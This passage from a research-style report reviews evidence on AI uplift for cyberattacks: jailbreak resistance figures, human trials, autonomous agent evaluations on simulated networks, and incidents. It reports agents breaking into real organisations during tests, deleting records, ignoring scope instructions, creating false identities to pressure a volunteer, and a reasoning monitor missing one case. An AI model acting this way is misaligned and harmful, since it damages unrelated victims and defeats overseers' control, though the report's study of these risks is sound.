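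OpenAI reported better results in September for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. Cyber jailbreaks from previous rounds produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which include how much ability a jailbreak preserves.

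The Astra card gives no result from AISI in its account of jailbreak testing, so it is hard to say whether the institute would still succeed within hours. The private firms' failure is weaker evidence than a failure by AISI would be, because AISI had broken the earlier models.

In Anthropic's results, Fable 5 also resisted jailbreaks better than the company's earlier models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public contest with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Most tasks in the automated test were simple, and Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

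### The friction that remains

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a frontier model is safe to release. The evidence supports this recommendation. A poor jailbreak can still ruin a model's answers, but developers cannot assume that an attacker will use a poor one. If a good jailbreak removes almost no ability, tests of models with their safeguards off, such as those of Fable 5.1's exploits against Firefox, are a reasonable guide to what a successful jailbreaker could get from those models.

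Removing this obstacle probably helps beginners most, because they are the least able to spot and fix a wrong answer. Better answers remove one common reason for giving up, but they do not give beginners the judgement to choose a target or recognise when an intrusion is going wrong.

Getting a jailbreak and keeping it working is still difficult, and has become more so according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. That difficulty depends on developers continuing to find and fix jailbreaks faster than attackers can use them. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. This argument is much less convincing for a universal jailbreak that works throughout a long task, because it may defeat several of the barriers.

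A jailbroken model can keep its abilities without giving attackers uplift over what they could do with other models. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June, and the model found flaws that Anthropic later confirmed many weaker models could also find. None of these measurements include the parts of an attack that depend on the victim. For example, the simulated networks AISI used to test GPT-5.5 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

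## Trials of people attempting attacks with and without AI

A jailbroken model may be of little use to someone who cannot direct it, even if the model keeps its abilities. A RAND trial found no statistically significant evidence that 2025 chatbots helped non-experts complete an attack. Smaller studies found that AI helped beginners with parts of the work, and one from November 2026 found a large gain for experienced testers who used an agent.

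### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills. Half could use AI and half did the same work without it. The AI tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

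The tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves hidden text as proof. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND built three attack chains from these tasks, each meant to represent a complete attack. According to a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. They therefore had to carry out the attack steps themselves.

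AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains, at almost any skill level. On the easiest of the three chains, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For technical participants, the gain was 5 points. The 18-point figure covers only novices on that chain, so it doesn't measure the advantage for AI users in general. RAND calls the evidence for a larger gain among novices "limited". On the two harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI.

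AI users who finished a challenge also tended to finish sooner. Novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. They are harder to interpret than the completion rates because, even with random assignment, the people who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, their slow times would reduce its measured speed advantage.

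### Where participants got stuck

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. It saw less evidence of "execution" uplift, an extra boost at every step. Novices with a chatbot were more likely to get started but still unlikely to finish anything difficult.

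This is fairly good evidence for the friction argument, at least for chatbots of that generation. The later steps of an attack depend on what the earlier ones turned up, so general advice helps less with them. But getting started matters too, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, since people who would once have given up early may now carry on.

RAND concluded that model refusals also made participants less efficient. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial doesn't show how much a jailbreak would have helped, because it compared guarded models with no AI and had no group using unguarded models.

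### Why a non-significant result does not mean no effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. A result that misses this standard is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one if few people took part.

RAND's trial had about 78 people with AI and 79 without. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference in completion rates can be as much as 16 percentage points. The trial could easily miss a real gain of 10 points, which would matter a lot if thousands of people tried the same thing.

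The margin of error is wider for novices alone. If, for illustration, half of the participants were novices, and 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain against 48% of those with it, the 95% confidence interval around the 18-point gap that RAND observed would run from about −3 to +39 points. AI might have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate. If the true gain were 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result less than 40% of the time. Raising that to the customary 80% would take about 110 novices in each group. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

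RAND's trial was not unusually small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, in fields from biology to education. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants. If a study of that size splits its participants evenly into two groups, the measured difference between the groups has a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points.

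The hard chains have a different problem, which is that a task almost everyone fails cannot show whether AI brought people closer to succeeding. The results can still set an upper limit on the success rate. If none of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%.

Chance could still have produced the 18-point difference, so it does not count as a finding. But the trial does rule out that chatbots turned most novices into competent attackers within a day, because an effect that large would have been clear among 157 people.

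A null result also depends on which models people used. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, a weakness that had lessened by 2026.

### Two studies of beginners

"Script kiddie" is a mocking name for an attacker with little skill who depends on other people's code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt. They broke each task into steps that looked harmless, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. Ten models from four families rarely refused when given one step at a time, although they identified the safety concerns in separate tests. Most produced functionally complete code.

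The researchers then gave the tasks to 38 novices, who made 101 attempts. On average, those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further than those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain was probably real but could have ranged from slight to substantial. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than a randomly chosen one without it. This result was less conclusive, because the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks, which is plausible, since both estimates favor participants with the code.

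Getting one step further is much easier than completing an attack, which may be why this small study found a significant effect and RAND's larger one did not. Experts had also worked out the steps in advance, so participants skipped a large part of an attacker's job. Still, the study shows that a beginner with a sound plan may not need a jailbreak to get the code.

*Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested how AI affects reverse engineering, the skill of working out what a program does from its compiled form. Attackers use this skill to look for flaws. The study included 24 novices and 24 experts, recruited during 2024 and 2025. Each participant worked on two programs, one with an AI assistant and one without, and then wrote up how each program worked. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about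 98%, to the level of the experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly.

The experts saved time on standard algorithms, which participants with AI recognised up to 2.4 times as fast, but lost some of it to false leads from the AI. EURECOM, a French engineering school with a researcher on the team, reports in its summary of the study that in about 20% of sessions participants pursued nonexistent flaws that the AI had suggested, spending up to twice as long on those parts of the program. Experts were among those most affected. Participants trusted the vulnerability-search feature least, and it was the only feature whose use was associated with a poorer understanding of the program.

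For these "novices", the researchers mostly approached people they knew who had already used AI for reverse engineering, rather than members of the general public. Many were students who had taken relevant courses. Participants did not attempt any attacks, and they could read the code but could not test their ideas about the program by running it. A novice who understands a program as well as an expert may still be unable to exploit it.

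### The Hack The Box competition

Far more people took part in a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Over 72 hours in November 2025, teams tackled 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with the 958 that worked without AI. Among these teams, all of which attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of those with AI solved at least one, compared with 46% of those without.

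Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each of the 36 challenges, then averaged the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to hard challenges. If 3% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a challenge, the ratio is 3, although the gap is only two percentage points. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

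The advantage shrank towards the top of the rankings, from 3.2 times overall to 2.84 among the top quarter of teams and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team 32. AI teams' speed advantage, by contrast, grew from 1.4 times overall to 4.1 times among the top 5%, though weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams (IT Brief New Zealand, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, 2026). These weaker teams often got stuck in unproductive loops, which the company attributed to poor oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) also reported in August that AI made teams faster but the top human team solved more.

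Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the results as possibly the largest controlled dataset of their kind. The comparison was only partly controlled, because everyone faced the same challenges but nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI. The teams that had set up an agent before the competition may have been keener or more skilled, and the human side included more than 500 teams that tried and solved nothing. The figures for the top 5% may also be based on as few as six AI teams. The report's main recommendation, that companies should train their staff to work with AI, would benefit the company behind the report, which sells training.

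### Experienced testers with an agent

A trial from November 2026 is a better guide to what skilled people can do with an agent. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Most had sustained or extensive experience. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and chose at random which member of each pair could use AI. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company-style network, knowing only its entry address and which parts they were allowed to test.

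The testers with AI used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues picked this combination partly because safeguards would not frequently interrupt authorised testing. The testers did not use a jailbreak. The AI cost roughly $7 per participant, about 5% of what each one earned.

| Result after eight hours | With AI | Without AI |
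|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Testers who found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who strayed beyond the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The number who reached the internal network matters most for real attacks. All 40 testers got into the outer zone, which faces the internet, but without AI most got no further. The share who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI. That difference is large enough for a trial of 40 people to establish, with an approximate 95% interval of 24 to 76 points if the pairing is ignored.

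Running without a person, the same agent found 22 weaknesses in the outer zone but never reached the internal network, and it kept working on one application that led nowhere. When one tester's agent stalled on that application, the tester sent it to a different one, and it reached the internal network from there. Another tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the tester told it to keep looking and it broke through. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped. In these cases the testers decided where to spend the remaining hours and left most of the technical work to the agent. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, though, so its failure is weak evidence that an agent needs a person.

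AI also made the testers less careful about staying within the permitted scope. Testers with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside it, compared with 8 by testers without AI, and four people accounted for most of the 505. The agents sometimes targeted these systems despite explicit instructions not to. Criminals do not care about permission, but an agent that targets systems at random may be easier for defenders to notice.

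The trial covered one network and one combination of model and software, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other setups. Within the trial, however, the tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

### Who gains most

The studies disagree about whether beginners or experts benefit more.

| Study | Participants | AI help | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND) | 157 non-experts | Chatbots | Novices possibly more than technical participants, but not significantly |
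| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | AI-written code | The weaker novices most |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Assistant for reading code | Novices greatly, experts hardly at all |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | Supervised agents | Lower-ranked teams in challenges solved, top teams in speed |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 mostly experienced testers | Agent | Experienced testers greatly; no comparison with novices |

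Most of these trials suggest that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. In the study by Che and colleagues, participants below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their distance from the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. But three other studies point in the same direction. AI helps beginners more because it supplies general knowledge that they lack and experts already have.

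The result from Yu and colleagues contradicts the idea that experts gain little. The kind of AI probably explains part of the disagreement. The reverse engineers had an assistant from 2024 or 2025 that commented on code, whereas the penetration testers had a 2026 agent that could run commands and respond to the results. Experts have little need for explanations but can make good use of an agent that works quickly. This fits the competition results, in which strong teams used agents to go much faster and weak teams got stuck. The tasks also differed, and no study has given novices and experts the same modern agent and the same complete attack, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

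On cybercrime forums, experienced programmers saved time and beginners complained. This pattern looks more like the trial with an agent than the studies of beginners. Forum users were trying to finish something and make money from it, while the studies of beginners mostly gave credit for partial progress.

The people who gain most from AI may not be the ones who do the most additional harm. By these studies' measures, a novice who gets one step further into a task has gained a lot, even if the attack stops there and does no damage to a town council's website. An experienced attacker who gets from that website into the network holding residents' records has achieved a much more serious breach. On the present evidence, AI does more to widen the pool of people who can begin an attack, but the clearest increase in successful intrusions came from people who were already experienced.

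### What such trials miss

Participants in these trials have little reason to persist. Yu and colleagues paid each tester 1,000 yuan (about $150) regardless of how many weaknesses they found, and Basque and colleagues gave out $50 gift cards. A criminal who expects a ransom can keep trying for months. That is long enough for a beginner to learn hacking and how to get good work out of a model, but eight hours is too short for either. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed regard users' skill with AI as a problem for the whole field, because it varies between people and changes with experience. A criminal can also buy what they cannot obtain themselves, such as a stolen password, or give up on a difficult target and try many easier ones.

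Other features of the trials make attacks look easier than they are. The organisers choose the target and know that somebody can break into it. RAND's targets had nobody watching for intruders or removing them. Participants did not risk arrest or have to turn stolen data into money. Their lack of motivation makes attacks look harder, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

Trials are also slow. Paskov and colleagues heard that a model may change while a study is still running, and that working "without AI" becomes harder to define as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns.

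RAND published its results in May 2026, nine months after the release of the newest chatbot it tested. By then, attackers could already use agents instead of working through a chatbot. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to agents based on the Claude models of April 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built.

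## Tests and accidents in which AI agents carried out the attack themselves

An agent carries out the steps that people in RAND's trial had to do themselves, so the person directing it needs much less skill. During 2026, agents went from finishing part of a simulated attack to finishing all of it without human help. During tests, several also got into the systems of real organisations that nobody had chosen as targets.

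### RAND's challenges, attempted by agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge, including the harder ones that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. Model fees for the full set came to less than $20.

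RAND concludes that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the researchers operated the agents themselves rather than recruiting novices. A beginner might not notice that a process has hung, or might give the agent an unclear goal. But these obstacles are much smaller than learning to break into a computer, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

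Some of the agents' speed may have come from the test set-up. The researchers saw one agent use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. A real organisation that repairs only part of the damage after a break-in could likewise make the next agent's attack quicker.

RAND expects the danger to be greatest for systems whose owners have not installed security updates. When asked, an agent can write and run code that exploits a published flaw, so many more people can now attack a town council that is six months behind on its updates.

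### The 32-step company network

AISI tests agents on longer attacks using a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It limited the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. An attacker could do the same without extra skill by paying for a longer run.

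Later models finished the attack. The table combines the paper's results with those in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
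| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

With 10 million tokens, the number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 to 9.8. Opus 4.6 needed 100 million tokens to reach about 16 steps. A secondary summary, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, conflates the two results by describing Opus 4.6's score of about 15.6 steps, at roughly £65 an attempt, as a sixfold improvement in 18 months.

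Counting steps also makes partial attacks look more complete than they are. The best single run in the original paper finished 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The slowest work was still to come. (AISI has since put the whole attack at 20 hours, so these human times are rough.)

An agent must be very reliable to finish 32 steps in a row. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would imply about 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can retry a step that fails. But the calculation helps explain how a newer version of the same model could finish twice as many attacks after what may have been a modest improvement.

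AISI's second network simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power station. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than two of the attack's seven steps on average. By May, the newer Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In February it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not say by how much. The longest task in its tests takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

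Agents could carry out the individual techniques some time before they could combine them. By late 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models' success rate on the company's hardest self-contained tasks had risen from almost zero to about 60% within months. The same models still could not run a whole intrusion without human help. They wrote correct commands but lost track of the network, drifted from the goal and did not change plans that were failing. AISI's results suggest that models overcame much of this weakness within six months, at least on undefended networks.

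### Zero Energy

AISI planted a weakness in each of its earlier networks for the agent to find. It spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted weakness. The network is that of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research, and its design follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

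| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All twelve attempts succeeded, which is a small sample but makes a true success rate below 75% on this network very unlikely. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody has published times for human attackers on the same network, and that the five months some coverage contrasted with this run was the time taken to build the test, not to pass it.

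Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its networks before. This matters to defenders because installing every update protects only against known flaws.

The result has two important limits. A mistake in the set-up gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started partly inside the network. In the next version, AISI will separately test breaking in from outside and spreading once inside. The network is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder has fewer ways in but less to search through.

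For many models, breaking into a network from outside may still be harder than taking it over once inside. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a comparison of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Starting with a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control every time, and three other models also managed to take over the whole network. Without a login, only Mythos broke in and took control. But Booz Allen found that adding inexpensive software to a low-ranked model made it more capable than its rank suggested, so a model's score alone can understate what an attacker could do with it and good supporting software.

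Whether an attack is profitable depends on its cost as well as its success rate. In the invented example of the town council, each attempt brought in about $310 on average, so an attack costing $168 would be profitable. That calculation leaves out the work of choosing the council and collecting the money, and it assumes that the agent would do as well against the council as the other figures in the example imply.

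It also assumes that the attacker can use the model without its safeguards. AISI had disabled them, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on the riskier kinds of cyber help. An attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working through a run of about 15 hours, and every action in that time could alert the developer.

Someone with an open-weight model does not have that problem. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that this open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's June model on three new networks with stronger security, although neither model completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models with safeguards on cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. An attacker can therefore get roughly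 the cyber ability of last summer's best models without jailbreaking anything. For now, jailbreaking the newest models would add the few months of progress since then, including the ability to beat Zero Energy.

### Networks with defenders

Zero Energy had automated controls but, like AISI's earlier networks, no security team to investigate an alarm. Lohn's example showed how much even a small risk of detection can hold attackers back, so these simulations leave out one of an attacker's main difficulties.

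In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacking several undefended networks succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time. When other AI agents defended the same kinds of network, success fell to between 0% and 55%. Opus 4.6 was the best attacker by a wide margin, but models that an organisation could run on its own computers defended competently against it. The outcome depended most on how well the defenders could monitor the network.

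*AgentCyberRange* (2026), by a different group, also found weaknesses in the agents that a good security team could use. The agents exploited real flaws in web software and moved through networks like those of a business. But their results varied a lot between runs, they missed less obvious ways in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. Both studies date from the first half of 2026 and tested weaker models than GPT-6. Nobody has yet published a test of an Astra-class model against people who are trying to stop it.

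How reassuring this is depends on whether the victim has such defences. A bank has people watching its network at night, but a council whose only technician goes home for the weekend might not, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy was short enough to fit into a weekend several times. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

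### Irregular's tests on real products

Agents might do well on any simulated network because of choices its builders made. Irregular's newer tests, described in *FrontierCyber*, instead use real phones, routers, databases and online services with their ordinary defences in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. The agent gets a fixed starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden marker that proves it reached the goal.

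An agent that retrieves the marker has shown that the flaw works on a product as people use it. This answers a common objection to claims about AI and hacking, that a flaw in a program's code may be useless in practice because the faulty part never runs or an attacker cannot reach it. However, Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge is, since it does not know the solution in advance. Products also change, so two models' scores are comparable only if they were tested on the same version of the challenges at the same time.

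Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Long simulated operations | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

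In total, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals are more reliable than the results for each difficulty level. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so Irregular's difficulty estimates were evidently quite inaccurate.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws still unknown to the makers of the affected products, and wrote working exploits for them. One was in a widely used database system and another in an up-to-date phone. A third was in a common web browser. Irregular had turned off one of the browser's defences, and the flaw would not have been enough to take over the browser in its normal configuration. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects.

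The score for avoiding detection hardly changed, while almost everything else improved. If that holds for other tests, the newest agents are much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed, and a watchful security team would be more valuable. But the score comes from a small part of a suite of 22 tasks, and Irregular has so far mentioned penalties for setting off alarms only as a possible addition to its tests on real products.

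Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI thinks its results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's rating of the model as Critical. According to OpenAI, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Irregular and AISI are probably describing different degrees of hardening. A small, well-configured office network counts as hardened by AISI's standard but is much easier to break into than the best-protected products. Most public websites are closer to the office network in how well they are protected.

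### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026, agents also broke into real systems by accident, without being jailbroken. Anthropic's models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that normally protect a released model, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. These cases therefore show roughly what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak that completely defeated those safeguards.

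Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. In each, Claude was given a practice challenge with an invented target and told it had no internet access. It did have access, and it attacked organisations unrelated to the test. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

| Model | What it reached | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to outside organisations | Broke in after failing to abort its task |
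| Opus 4.7 | A company's login details and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real; deleted some records |
| Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that installed its malicious software package, and further systems of a security company | The public software repository removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

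The victims' defences did little to interrupt the attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers all but the Opus 4.6 case, reports that Claude used only basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The lack of monitoring, a weakness of the simulated networks, was apparently realistic for these victims.

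The incidents also weaken Herley's argument that most people are protected because worthwhile targets take effort to find. The research model scanned thousands of systems and attacked one that was easy to enter, and a criminal could have an agent do the same with little effort.

But the incidents do not show that an agent can break into an organisation chosen in advance. The agents could move on from anything difficult, and their victims were by definition organisations with weaknesses an agent could find. Once inside, the agents were still looking for the hidden text that would complete the exercise. No one tried to sell the data or demand a ransom, so these last stages of a profitable crime remain untested.

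Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no similar cases. Most of the transcripts involved no instruction to attack anything, and most models under test could not reach the internet, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such intrusions happen.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after further study. In July it blamed mainly the set-up and thought the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against what their trainers intended. The models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task even when it could cause harm. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

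These results matter for misuse because a model's own reluctance is one of its safeguards, and it was the only one left in these tests, where it proved unreliable. Even the research model that stopped may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a considerable improvement, but the newer models always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before acting, so they could behave differently towards real systems.

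### Other developers' agents, and the people who stopped one

OpenAI's agents had caused a similar incident before Anthropic began its search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents used a zero-day, which made the intrusion more skilled than those in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

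Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, according to Martin. In most cases across all four developers, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of all Mythos 5 runs, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

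In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure one of the project's volunteers into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the first unauthorised action and ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

The agent failed here because it needed a person's approval and did not get it, which is the kind of friction the sceptics describe. AISI warns against relying on this. It says that in several of the cases the agent failed only because someone was vigilant, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

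Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos draws a more reassuring lesson from the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide whether an attack succeeds. The evidence largely supports him, since most of the agents got in through weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have removed. But many organisations have never managed to follow that practice, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that it will protect those that do follow it less well than before.

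Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have prevented its own three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and treated the targets as simulated. To get the same results from the public version of Fable, an attacker would first have had to bypass the classifiers, but the monitoring behind them might not have detected the attack.

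## How often AI is used in attacks, from provider records and wider counts

Tests show what AI models can do in an attack, but not how often attackers use them. Evidence of use comes from AI companies, which can read what people ask their models to do, and from security firms and governments, which count break-ins. It suggests that attackers use AI widely, mainly to prepare attacks. None of these sources gives a reliable figure for the share of all attacks that involve AI, or for the smaller share that depend on a jailbreak.

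### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

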